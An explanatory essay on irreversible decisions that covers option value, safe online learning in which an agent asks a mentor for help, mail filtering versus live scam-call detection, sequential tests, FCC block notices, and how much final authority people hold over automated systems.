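Economists have used "option value" for two slightly different quantities. Fisher argues that his formula and that of Dixit and Pindyck are equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, finds that one measures the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to preserve, while the other measures the net value of preserving. The phone example with q = 0.5 shows the difference. A network that waits without learning pays 7 and one that waits and learns pays 4, so learning is worth 3. But a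 network that can't wait pays 6, so being able to wait is worth only 2. A company deciding whether to pay for a delay needs the net value.

A more technical exception arises when the decision is not all-or-nothing. If a government can develop just a third of the land, for example, it is less obvious that irreversibility should make it develop less. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, conclude that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. It fails if people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another. This exception matters little for a choice between blocking a call and connecting it, but it could matter for a bank that can release part of a payment.

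### Learning when errors are permanent

In the phone network example, the probabilities and costs were already known. Many systems have to learn how to act from experience, which is much harder when errors are permanent.

In **online learning**, a program called an agent faces one case after another and has to perform well while it learns. Its **regret** is the gap between its results and those of a reference rule. Under a standard guarantee, the average regret per case approaches zero as the number of cases grows. The agent can usually achieve this by trying everything and seeing what works, because good results later make up for any early mistake.

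Learning by trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent that has to choose between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, but the agent has no information about which is which. It can find out only by trying one, and by then it may be too late to switch.

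Even a low average error rate can make catastrophe likely over many cases. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each case, its chance of avoiding it in all of 1,000 independent cases is about 37% (0.999^1000).

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore allow the agent to consult a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current case. By "catastrophe" they mean any harm that nobody can repair, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. For case t, x is the information about the case, y is the agent's action and π(x) is the mentor's. The function μ gives the probability that an action avoids catastrophe in this case, assuming that none has happened before. After T cases, the agent's regret is

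R = ∏ μ(x, π(x)) − ∏ μ(x, y)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the probabilities for all T cases, so regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding every catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent should bring regret close to zero, and the share of cases in which it asks should also approach zero.

In general, no agent can both avoid catastrophe and ask its mentor for help only rarely. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of decisions on which the agent asks approaches zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The agent asks too rarely to cover most sections, so it has to guess in those it hasn't asked about.

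The result is much better under further assumptions. The most important is **local generalisation**, which means that the mentor's answer to one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. In symbols, for any two cases x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. The agent must also know a set of rules that contains the mentor's rule, and this set must be simple enough for an agent to learn from when mistakes are not permanent. For some sets, the cases must also be spread out enough that they don't all fall in one small region.

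With n numbers describing each case, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem gives these upper limits:

expected regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

expected number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Regret therefore approaches zero as T grows, and the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of cases. To achieve this, the agent gives a weight to each rule that the mentor might be following and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers. It chooses a rule according to these weights and takes the action that rule gives, but asks the mentor instead if the case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor recommended that action. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and asking about unfamiliar cases keeps each mistake from being too dangerous.

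In the sequel, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents whose actions change the situations they will face later. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier work judged the agent only on the situations it reached, so an agent that had caused irreversible damage could still count as successful if it then did as well as it could. Under the stricter comparison, total regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out constants and logarithms, so the average regret and the frequency of questions still approach zero.

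They may approach it very slowly. By this formula, the agent asks questions in about 3% of a million cases if one number describes each case, and in about 53% if ten numbers do. The constants could change these figures a great deal, but describing a phone call or a payment usually takes more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because the agent needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar cases.

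### What a real reviewer can't promise

The mentor in these theorems answers every question before the agent has to act, and the case does not get worse in the meantime. In terms of the phone example, q is zero. A reviewer who needs two minutes to judge a 90-second call breaks this assumption, so the proof gives no guarantee, however good the reviewer's judgment is.

The mentor also follows one fixed rule, so it always gives the same answer to the same case. Real reviewers may disagree, and a tired reviewer may judge a call differently from a rested one. A fixed rule can also become outdated. If scammers start to imitate a pattern that used to be harmless, the mentor's old answers about that pattern are no longer safe to reuse.

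The mentor's answer must depend only on information that the agent also has. A reviewer who listens to the conversation knows more than a classifier that only has data about the calling number, and may rightly give opposite answers to two calls that look identical to the classifier. The extra information makes the reviewer more useful for the current call, but the classifier can't safely apply the answer to the next one.

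Finally, the theorems guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so if the mentor often causes catastrophes, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

The method still suggests that when a mistake would be permanent, a case's unfamiliarity is a reason to ask a person for help, even if the classifier's score looks decisive, provided the answer can arrive in time. Many systems send people the cases whose scores are close to the threshold. But a classifier can give an extreme score to a case unlike anything in its training data, and such a score may mean very little.

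## Filtering stored mail and judging a live call

Asking a person about an unfamiliar case helps only if the answer can still change what happens. It usually can with email, because the message stays on a server while the person decides. A phone call continues or ends in the meantime, and the classifier has to judge it before most of the evidence exists.

### How a mail filter works

When one mail server contacts another to deliver a message, the receiving server first learns the sending server's network address. It can refuse the message then, for instance because the address is on a list of known spam sources. Otherwise it receives the whole message, and a classifier scores it based on its text, links, attachments and the record of the servers that handled it.

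The server then delivers the message to the inbox, files it as junk or refuses it. Wrongly refusing a message is harder to correct than wrongly filing it as junk, so a sensible operator sets a higher threshold for refusing.

The simplest classifiers count words, which makes it easy to see how a user's correction becomes training data. Suppose a filter was trained on 200 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones. The phrase "earlier appointment" appeared in four of the spam messages and one of the legitimate ones, so whenever a new message contains it, the filter multiplies the odds of spam by 4.

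But one of those four spam messages was the hospital's email, which the filter had wrongly filed and counted as spam. When the patient moves it back to the inbox, the counts become 3 in 199 spam messages and 2 in 201 legitimate ones. The multiplier falls to about 1.5, and the hospital's next email is more likely to reach the inbox.

Modern filters use much more than word counts, and a large provider combines corrections from many users, so one patient's click may change very little. The click is still good evidence, because the patient has read the whole message in their own time and usually knows whether they wanted it.

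The filter's mistakes get corrected only if somebody checks the junk folder. If the patient never opens it, a filter that learns from its own decisions keeps the hospital's email as an example of spam and becomes slightly more likely to repeat the mistake. Many mail services also delete junk after about 30 days, and then nobody can correct the error.

People have less reason to check their junk folder as spam filters improve. Suppose someone receives 20 honest emails and 20 spam messages a day, and the filter catches all the spam and misfiles one honest email in 1,000. About seven honest emails a year end up in the junk folder, along with 7,300 spam messages. The person has to skim about 1,000 spam messages to find each honest one, and could reasonably stop checking. The errors then become permanent in practice, even though the person could still recover the emails.

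### Stored mail can be lost and calls can be stored

Mistakes about email are often reversible and mistakes about calls often are not, but this depends on what the system does with the message or the call.

| What the system does | Can the recipient still get the content? | Does the sender find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Files an email as junk | Yes, until the service deletes it | Usually not |
| Refuses an email | Only if the sender tries again | Usually, through a failure notice |
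| Accepts an email and silently deletes it | No | No |
| Blocks a call and sends a notice | Only if the caller tries again | Yes, if the notice gets through |
| Blocks a call without a notice | Only if the caller tries again | Not reliably |
| Sends a call to voicemail | Yes, whatever the caller recorded | Yes |

An email that the server refuses is much like a blocked call with a notice. The recipient learns nothing, but the sender still has the text and can send it from another address or call. Silent deletion is worse than most blocked calls because the sender believes the message has arrived. One reason operators do it is that spammers often forge the sender's address, so a failure notice sent later may go to a stranger.

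Voicemail turns a call into a stored message that the patient can replay and a classifier can score in full. But the patient can't ask a question or accept an organ by voicemail, and the hospital may not want to leave medical details where a relative could hear them. Patients may also not know they have a message, as happened to some of the British patients with BT landlines.

Some messages lose their value while they sit in storage. An email with a login code that expires after ten minutes is useless by the evening, even if the recipient finds it. But blocking an automated call about next month's dental check-up does little harm, because a computer can play the same recording tomorrow.

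An error is recoverable if the content survives, somebody notices the error, and the message is still useful by then. A misfiled email often meets all three conditions, but a call that the network cuts off mid-conversation rarely does. The contrast between email and phone calls is therefore a convenient shorthand for the difference between recoverable and unrecoverable errors.

### What a live call takes away

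A mail filter scores a finished message, but a classifier judging a live call has only what the two people have said so far, and the most revealing sentence may come near the end. A man who says he is from the bank and asks how you are could be honest. It becomes much clearer that he is a scammer when he asks you to move your savings to a "safe account", but by then you may have your banking app open.

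A live call also leaves much less time. If a mail filter takes an extra minute, or the user reads the message the next day, usually nobody minds. During a phone call, a warning that arrives a minute late may come after the transfer.

Retrieval is harder too, even if the phone records everything. If a call is cut off after 40 seconds, the recording can't contain the appointment that the hospital and the patient would have made in the second minute.

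This also makes the classifier hard to correct. A patient who finds the hospital's email can read it and see that it was genuine. Someone who hangs up on a caller after a warning often never learns who it was, so they can't give the classifier a reliable label. If the caller was honest, the operator may record the false alarm as a success.

Finally, a classifier's warning during a call changes the rest of the conversation, whereas filtering a stored email doesn't change its words. An honest caller may then have to prove who they are, while a scammer may have an explanation ready, such as that the bank's security calls often set off warnings.

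Developers who measure error rates on recorded calls can't observe this effect, because the people in the recordings received no warnings. Their results show how well the classifier recognises scams in conversations it did not influence, but not how many scams it would stop.

### Deciding while the evidence arrives

A live classifier has to decide when to stop collecting evidence as well as how to classify the call. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this kind of problem during the Second World War. It let inspectors stop testing a batch of goods as soon as the evidence was strong enough, instead of testing a fixed number of items every time.

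Wald's **sequential test** compares two hypotheses, in this case that a call is a scam and that it is honest. After each piece of evidence x, the system updates a likelihood ratio:

Λ = [P(x₁ | scam) ÷ P(x₁ | honest)] × [P(x₂ | scam) ÷ P(x₂ | honest)] × …

The ratio starts at 1 and rises with each piece of evidence that is more common in scams. The system flags the call if Λ reaches an upper boundary A and clears it if Λ falls to a lower boundary B. Between the two, it continues to listen. If α is the acceptable false positive rate and β is the acceptable share of missed scams, the boundaries are approximately

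A = (1 − β) ÷ α

B = β ÷ (1 − α)

With a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, A is 95 and B is about 1/20.

Suppose a program labels each speaker's turn as suspicious or ordinary. It labels 40% of turns suspicious in scams and 10% in honest calls. A suspicious turn then multiplies Λ by 4, and an ordinary one multiplies it by 2/3. Four suspicious turns in a row raise Λ to 256, and the system flags the call. Eight ordinary turns in a row lower it to 0.04, and the system clears the call.

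Most calls contain a mixture, and by Wald's approximation the test averages about 13 turns for both kinds of call. A test with a fixed number of turns would need 30 for the same error rates. The sequential test saves time because it stops early in obvious cases and runs longer only in difficult ones.

The upper boundary controls the error rates, but the probability that a call is a scam also depends on the base rate. On the phone network with one scam in 1,000 calls, a Λ of 95 means a scam probability of only about 8.7%. The probability reaches the 1/3 threshold for cutting off a call when Λ is about 500, which takes at least five suspicious turns in a row.

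### The price of another turn

Wald's boundaries come from the error rates somebody is willing to accept. We can also set them by comparing what the next turn might reveal with the harm that could happen while the system waits.

The call from the previous section had a 0.3 probability of being a scam. Blocking it had an expected loss of 7, and letting it through had one of 6. Suppose the system can wait for one more turn of the conversation before deciding. A suspicious turn would raise the probability to about 0.63, and the system would block the call. An ordinary turn would lower it to about 0.22, and the system would let the call through. If a scammer can't complete the scam during that turn, waiting reduces the expected loss from 6 to 4.3.

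If h is the chance that a scammer completes the harm during that turn, the expected loss is 4.3 + 2.4h. Hearing the turn is worthwhile if h is below about 0.71.

At a starting probability of 0.5, waiting for the same turn has no value. Even an ordinary turn would only lower the probability to 0.4, still above the threshold of 1/3, so the system would block the call whatever was said, and waiting would only give a scammer more time.

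The risk of waiting also rises during the call, from low while the caller introduces himself to high once the victim starts reading out a card number. A good system should therefore require less evidence as a payment gets closer, but this requires a way to detect how close the payment is.

### Why a phone call does not fit the test

Wald's test assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent and that the probabilities are known. Neither is true of a conversation. A caller who mentions a credit card in one turn is likely to mention it in the next, and counting both mentions as independent evidence would make the system too confident.

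More seriously, the scammer chooses the order of the turns. He can chat about the weather for eight turns until the system clears the call, then ask for the money. Even if the system keeps listening, his harmless opening still counts in his favour, so four suspicious turns would raise Λ from 0.04 to only about 10.

One remedy is to reset Λ to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Quality engineers call this rule CUSUM and use it to detect when a machine has started to go wrong. With this rule, the four suspicious turns raise Λ to 256 however long the caller has chatted beforehand. But the system never clears a call, so an honest conversation will set off an alarm if it goes on long enough.

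### The same calls, live and in retrospect

In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy five large language models lose by judging a call before it ends. After each speaker's turn, each model received the transcript so far and answered "fraud" or "safe". Shen and colleagues compared these answers with results from their earlier work, in which the models had judged complete calls.

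One set of Chinese transcripts came from authentic calls on public video platforms, and the other was synthetic. The synthetic set included honest conversations written to include suspicious words, such as one in which a customer service agent asks for a payment.

In a third condition, the live models could also answer "uncertain" and wait for more of the conversation. The table gives the precision on synthetic calls.

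| Model | Live | Live, with "uncertain" | In retrospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| GLM4 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Doubao | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ERNIE | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Four of the five models raised many more false alarms live than in retrospect. GPT-4's precision, sensitivity and accuracy imply that it flagged about 30% of the honest synthetic calls. If every honest call on a network looked like these and one call in 1,000 were a scam, GPT-4 would raise about 300 false alarms for each scam.

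But few honest calls are that suspicious, and on the authentic transcripts the difference in precision almost disappeared. GPT-4 had a precision of 1.00 in all three conditions, and the lowest live figure for any model was 0.94. So the extra false alarms seem to come mostly from honest calls that resemble scams.

Shen and colleagues found that the false alarms involved identity checks, financial information or urgent decisions. A hospital call asking a patient to confirm their date of birth and come in today involves both an identity check and an urgent decision. The honest callers most likely to be wrongly flagged may therefore be those with the most important reasons to call.

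On authentic calls, the models did catch more scams live than in retrospect. GPT-4 caught 98% live and 89% in retrospect, and Doubao caught 98% and 72%. This is probably because a live model judges the call again after every turn, which gives it more chances to catch a scam but also to flag an honest caller over a poorly chosen word.

### What "uncertain" costs

The "uncertain" option works like the space between Wald's two boundaries, except that the language model determines how much evidence is enough. Adding this option raised precision on synthetic calls for all five models. (The paper's text attributes a rise from 0.70 to 0.83 to Doubao, but its table shows this rise for GLM4.) On authentic calls, the share of scams caught fell from 98% to 94% for GPT-4 and from 100% to 92% for ERNIE.

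The transcripts include an honest call about changing a flight. The model without the option raised a false alarm at the 15th utterance, when the agent mentioned a "payment" for the change. With the option, the model waited and answered "safe" at the 28th and last utterance.

In the other call, a scammer pretended to be a police officer investigating credit card fraud. Without the option, the model flagged the call at the sixth utterance, after phrases such as "personal information". With it, the model waited until the tenth, when the scammer asked for details from the victim's ID card. A warning at that point could have helped only if the victim had not already answered.

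Several features of the study limit how far its numbers apply to real calls. The models worked from finished transcripts, whereas a phone has to transcribe speech during the call and will make mistakes. The live and retrospective results came from separate studies. Although the title refers to a warning, nobody on these calls received one, and Shen and colleagues leave tests with users to future work.

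The models are also out of date. Newer ones may well be better at recognising that a payment to an airline is normal, which would reduce the false alarms. But part of the gap exists because the rest of a live call has not happened yet. If a scammer and an honest caller begin with the same ten sentences, no model can use those sentences to tell them apart.

### How much the first seconds reveal

StreamFraudNet, the phone-scam detector by Vo and colleagues mentioned earlier, is a more recent system that works directly from sound and needs no transcript. It cuts the audio into two-second pieces and analyses five at a time, so it gives its first score after 10 seconds and a new one every 2 seconds. Each score combines the results from all the audio so far.

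Vo and colleagues measured how the classifier's AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) changed as it processed more of each call. The last column of the table roughly converts these figures into sensitivity, using the model with two equal bell curves.

| Audio heard | AUC | Scams caught at a false positive rate of 1% (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.953 | 52% |
| 20 seconds | 0.984 | 76% |
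| 40 seconds | 0.990 | 83% |
| 60 seconds | 0.996 | 92% |

The AUC hardly seems to change, but the estimates suggest that the extra 50 seconds matter a lot. If a system could check each call only once, waiting a minute would stop more scams than deciding after 10 seconds, as long as fewer than about 44% of the scams it could catch did their harm in between. The system has time to wait when a scammer spends half an hour winning someone's trust, but not when one asks for a login code straight away.

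A real system would check repeatedly, which lets it catch obvious scams early, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. A call gets 26 scores between the 10th and the 60th second. If each score had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, about 23% of honest calls would set off at least one. The scores for one call are closely related, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 1%. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate for the whole call rather than for a single check.

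### Why the scores may be too good

The English calls in this test came from scripts that a computer read aloud. They had no interruptions, background noise or bad lines, and they may contain clues that real calls lack. Vo and colleagues built a simple classifier that used only call length, and a combination of three versions reached an AUC of 0.86. Call length can't explain the result after 10 seconds, but this score shows that the scam and honest scripts differed in ways that had nothing to do with deception.

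On a larger Mandarin collection, StreamFraudNet correctly classified about 71% of 7,021 test calls. Labeling every call a scam would have been correct about 53% of the time. The system had trained on more than 21,000 calls from the same collection, so unfamiliar material is not the obvious explanation for its errors. A much larger model that reasons about the content of the call had reached 84%.

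The two results are hard to compare because the metrics (AUC and accuracy), languages and training all differed. But an operator would probably see worse performance on real calls than the English result suggests.

The study also can't show how quickly the system reacts to fraud, because its labels record whether a call was a scam but not when the deception began. A flag at 60 seconds is fast if the scammer makes his first false claim after 50 seconds, but too late if he makes it after 5 seconds and has the card number by 40. To measure reaction time, developers would need recordings with the key moments marked, which Vo and colleagues call for.

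Processing speed does not seem to be the obstacle, at least on a server with a powerful graphics processor. There, the system typically needed about 0.3 seconds to process a complete conversation, and the test conversations lasted 110 seconds on average, so almost all of the delay came from waiting for people to speak. An ordinary phone would be slower, and Vo and colleagues did not test one.

They advise against using such predictions to block calls automatically and say the predictions should support review by a person or under a policy. That seems right for a system with these results, but when a call is already under way, the only person certain to be available to review it is the one on the phone.

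### A warning that leaves the user in charge

Google's Scam Detection, a feature on some Android phones, analyses a phone conversation as it unfolds and warns the user if it finds a pattern typical of scams. The call continues unless the user decides to hang up.

A false alarm is less harmful under this arrangement than under automatic blocking, because an honest caller can still explain. The user also has information that the phone lacks, such as whether they asked the bank to ring back. But the scammer is trying to deceive the user, who may already be frightened or convinced by the time the warning appears.

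Google's feature is off by default, with good reason, since it involves a program listening to private conversations. Shen and colleagues expect users to worry about such monitoring, and Vo and colleagues say that practical use would require appropriate consent. The phone also beeps at the start of the call and during it so that the other person knows the feature is on. This is fair to honest callers, but the system therefore affects the conversation before it has found anything suspicious.

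A feature that people have to turn on protects only those who do. Suppose one user in ten turns it on, the phone gives a timely warning in 80% of scams, and half of the people warned hang up. The feature then stops 4% of all scams. Raising the warning rate to 95% would increase that to 4.75%, while doubling the number of people who turn the feature on would increase it to 8%. At this level of use, persuading more people to turn it on would stop far more scams than improving the classifier.

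False alarms also affect this calculation because, as Shen and colleagues warn, they may lead people to ignore the system or switch it off. Someone who has switched it off gets no warning of the next real scam.

### Notice to a caller who has been blocked

When a phone network blocks a call, it takes the decision away from both the caller and the person being called. In a February 2025 order, the FCC tried to ensure that callers at least find out, through a "Network Blocked" notice (code 603+).

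When an internet call fails, the network returns a three-digit code giving the reason, much as a web server returns 404 for a missing page. Networks used to return several different codes when a classifier blocked a call, including the ordinary 603, which means "Decline". CompliancePoint's *SIP 603+* explains that a caller who received one of these codes could not tell whether a classifier had blocked the call, the person had rejected it or a network error had occurred.

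The new version replaces "Decline" with "Network Blocked". According to Bandwidth's *SIP 603+ FAQ*, it also identifies the party that blocked the call and includes a web page, phone number or email address for complaints. Every company that carried the call has to pass the notice back towards the caller.

The FCC considered another code, 608, that could have carried similar information. But 608 would have put the contact details in an optional attachment, which some companies said would take years to introduce. The few networks already using 608 left the attachment out, so callers learned that a classifier had blocked them but not whose.

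Part of the notice can still get lost on the way because older telephone networks use a different set of codes. Their equivalent, code 21, does not distinguish a classifier's decision from other refusals. If a company receives code 21 and can't reasonably tell what it means, the order allows it to pass on the ordinary 603, which leaves the caller no better informed than before.

### What has happened since March 2026

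Bandwidth's *SIP 603+ rollout* announced that the company, which carries calls for businesses, would start passing on the notices in stages from 3 March, before the 25 March deadline. Twilio's *Elastic SIP Trunking* (2026) announced that Twilio, a similar company, would pass on the detailed information from 23 April, about four weeks after the deadline. Its examples link to complaint pages at T-Mobile and AT&T, but it says customers will see the information only if the blocking company provides it.

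In July, Questblue's *Getting a 603 Error?* (2026) still described what callers would learn "once 603+ is fully deployed". This suggests that the rollout was incomplete, although a phrase on a company's blog is weak evidence. The share of blocked calls that now produce a full notice would settle the question, but none of these companies reports it.

A notice can also reach the caller's equipment without reaching a person. Twilio's customers can find the details by downloading a technical record of the call. A call centre can automate this with software, but a receptionist who rings a patient from a desk phone probably won't know the record exists. The FCC accepts that callers may have to modify their equipment and expects most high-volume callers to do so.

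Some of the most common problems fall outside the rule. CompliancePoint points out that the rule does not cover calls that the network only labels "Scam Likely" or calls that an app on the recipient's phone rejects. In the caller's records, a call stopped by an app usually looks unanswered. A hospital could therefore receive no notices and still have trouble reaching its patients.

### What a notice can repair

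The FCC's rules require that a caller who disputes a block receive a status update within 24 hours. The industry has set itself further targets in its *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests*, which USTelecom revised or adopted in April 2026. Participating companies aim to settle ordinary disputes within two business days and critical ones, including those about urgent medical notices, within one. They commit to meeting these targets for at least 95% of valid requests.

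If the block turns out to be a mistake, the companies stop applying it to future calls. They may limit how long the correction lasts, because phone numbers change hands and callers change their habits.

Suppose a hospital makes 100 calls every working day from one line, and 40 of them go to a network that has started to block it. If the hospital takes ten working days to discover the problem, it loses 400 calls. If it receives a notice after the first blocked call and the company settles the dispute in two working days, it loses about 80. The notice prevents the loss of about 320 calls, but the hospital still loses those it makes to that network on the first morning.

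It can still help the patients whom the hospital tried to reach that morning, because the hospital now knows which calls failed and can send a text message, ring from another line or contact a relative. The message may still get through if there is enough time and another way to deliver it, as there usually is for a routine appointment.

The industry's document defines a "business day" as Monday to Friday, excluding public holidays, so a transplant centre that reports a block on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday for a result, even if the company treats the request as critical. An organ offer may not last that long, so someone at the centre has to notice the failure within minutes and try something else.

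Notices also alert scammers, who know to change numbers when their calls suddenly come back as "Network Blocked". The notices are probably still worth sending, because a large scam operation would soon realize anyway that nobody was answering, whereas a small clinic might not.

The person being called gets no such notice. The FCC requires companies to give subscribers, on request, a list of the calls blocked by services the subscriber opted into or did not opt out of. This list is the closest thing the phone network has to a junk folder. A patient could find the hospital's number on it, but would have to think to ask for the list, and it contains no messages.

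The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) restates the rule that a company must never block a call to 911 unless it knows without a doubt that the call is unlawful. In terms of the cost rule, this sets the threshold for blocking at practically 1. Companies must also make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centres and from the numbers that governments use for emergency announcements. A transplant centre's call to a patient would not normally fall into any of these groups, so the classifier's ordinary threshold applies.

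## What final authority means: approval, veto and advice

A phone that detects a likely scam could warn its user and leave the call connected, or it could announce that it will hang up in five seconds unless the user presses a key. Both designs could use the same classifier, and both give the user final authority. But if the user is too confused to do anything, the call continues after the warning and ends after the countdown.

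### Four arrangements

Engineers might describe either phone as having a "human in the loop". The phrase covers at least four arrangements:

- **Advice**: the machine recommends an action, and the person has to carry it out.
- **Approval**: the machine prepares the action but does nothing until the person agrees.
- **Veto**: the machine acts unless the person stops it in time.
- **Supervision after the fact**: the machine acts by itself, and the person can only correct it later.

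These correspond to parts of a ten-level scale developed for the remote control of underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The table uses the simplified version in *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003).

| Arrangement | Level | If the person does nothing | Example |
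|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2 to 4 | Nobody acts | A collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb |
| Approval | 5 | The machine does not act | A warship prepares its weapons automatically, but an operator has to press the fire button |
| Veto | 6 | The machine acts | A combat aircraft pulls up by itself if the pilot ignores a warning about the ground |
| Supervision after the fact | 7 to 9 | The machine's action stands | A mail filter moves a message to the junk folder |

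A single level of automation can't describe a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A phone network that labels suspicious calls automates the gathering and analysis almost completely but leaves the action to the customer. A committee of the US National Research Council recommended a similar division for air traffic control, in which information handling would be highly automated and human controllers would make most of the decisions.

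A person can therefore have full authority over an action while a machine controls what they know about it. If an engine catches fire during take-off, some airliners delay the fire bell until the aircraft has reached about 400 feet or a set time has passed. The delay is sensible, because a loud bell at the wrong moment could prompt a pilot to brake when it is no longer safe to stop, but it also prevents the pilot from responding to the warning during that time.

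### When nobody answers

Suppose the phone network from the earlier example sends its 1,094 flagged calls to reviewers. Of these, 95 are scams and 999 are honest. The reviewers are always right, but they decide in time on only 60% of the calls. The other 40% contain 38 scams and about 400 honest calls.

Suppose no reviewer rules on these calls before the deadline. If the network needs approval to cut off a call, all 38 scammers get through. If reviewers only have a veto, the network disconnects about 400 honest callers. If a missed scam does 20 units of harm and a wrong block does 10, the total harm is 760 units under approval and about 4,000 under veto. The classifier, the reviewers and the deadline are the same in both arrangements, so the whole difference comes from the **default on timeout**, which is what the system does when no person answers in time.

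The operator can set the default by applying the cost rule to the calls that reviewers don't decide in time. With these costs, the network should cut off these calls only if more than a third of them are scams. The default matters more when reviewers decide fewer calls in time. If they decide none, the network cuts off no calls under approval and every call the classifier flags under veto.

A person's silence can also be evidence about whether the system should act. A combat pilot who ignores a ground-collision warning may be unconscious, so the lack of a response makes it more likely that the aircraft needs to pull up by itself. But if a reviewer fails to answer because 30 other calls are waiting, the silence is not evidence about the call.

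A stop button is not always safe, because doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences. In Chiodo and colleagues' model, a person can write an emergency stop symbol, which halts the machine without any output. A driver can manage without a suggested route, but stopping the defences of a ship under missile attack would leave it without protection it needs.

Inagaki counts the person as the final authority only up to level 5, which excludes the veto. That seems right for a system that gives the person one second to object, but too strict for a bank that waits 24 hours before it cancels a customer's payment, because the customer has a real chance to object. A veto is a form of final authority only if the person can usually use it before the deadline.

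A veto can still be the better arrangement when time is short. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure for a leaking tube in a nuclear reactor's steam generator. The simulation compared approval, veto and automatic action followed by a report to the operator. The veto gave the shortest expected completion time, and automatic action was best for the operator's workload.

Some systems use different arrangements in different situations. The Aegis system, which defends warships, has a manual mode, a mode in which an operator has to press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for threats that leave too little time for a person to respond. Someone has to choose the mode beforehand, and this choice may matter more than anything an operator does during an attack.

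### The argument for a human final say

The usual argument for giving a person the final say has four premises:

1. The person can see errors that the machine can't.
2. The person has enough time and information to judge the case.
3. The person is free to disagree with the machine.
4. Others can hold the person responsible for the decision.

If all of these conditions are true, the person can stop some of the machine's errors and has a reason to try. Each condition can be false in a live decision.

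People often know things that a machine doesn't. A welfare officer, for example, may recognise hardship that nobody has documented. But people can correct only the errors they see, so if a reviewer sees only flagged cases, nobody checks the cases the system should have flagged but didn't. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. Even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no way to pass on the decision.

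Designers can add such a mechanism and give the reviewer a source of information that the classifier does not use. The premise is therefore plausible for a well-designed system, but adding a person is not enough to make it true.

The premise that a person has time to supervise the machine tends to fail when the person is most needed. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who argued in 1988 that people have the least attention to spare for a machine when they most need its help. Someone with enough time to instruct and monitor the machine could probably do the task without it. Laboratory results are mixed on whether people should decide when to switch on automation. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they made that choice themselves. Other researchers found that the computer should choose if the workload changes abruptly, and that tired people were less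 likely to use automation even when they should have.

Quiet periods also cause problems. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators have a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. After hours of inactivity, such an operator may have to understand an emergency within seconds.

Designers can sometimes give people more time to decide, for instance by warning earlier or delaying a payment. This works for many payments and some phone calls, but not for aircraft engine failures, which can happen at any moment.

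An operator can have formal authority and still not feel free to use it. According to the EDPS, operators may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. Its briefing gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that introduced a program in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the program. That alone doesn't show that they were deferring to it, because officers who felt free to disagree would also usually agree with a program that was usually right. To find out, we would need to know what they did when the program was wrong.

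A person with the authority to overrule a machine may also try to do so and fail, if overruling it requires a procedure they don't carry out. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He decided to land anyway and pushed the controls down, but did not follow the procedure for cancelling the climb. The autopilot corrected for his push as if it were a disturbance, so he pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

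Organisations can make it easier to disagree with a system by protecting people who overrule it in good faith and by giving them a control that works immediately. But holding reviewers responsible can make them less useful as a check on the system. If an employer punishes reviewers for cancelling a genuine alarm but not for confirming a false one, reviewers can avoid all blame by confirming every alarm.

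People harmed by a serious decision may also feel that somebody should be able to explain and answer for it. This could justify giving a human the final say even when a machine would make fewer mistakes. Those who rely on this reason should be willing to state how many additional mistakes they would accept.

### Comparing the person with the machine

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that the person should have the final say. A person who can overrule the machine's mistakes can also overrule its correct decisions, and the argument leaves out which happens more often and how much harm each does.

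Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose a way to make the comparison. It uses the error rates of the person and the machine, the base rate, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the simplest case, where correct decisions cost nothing, the machine has the lower expected loss if

p × C_FN × (m_H − m_M) > (1 − p) × C_FP × (f_H′)

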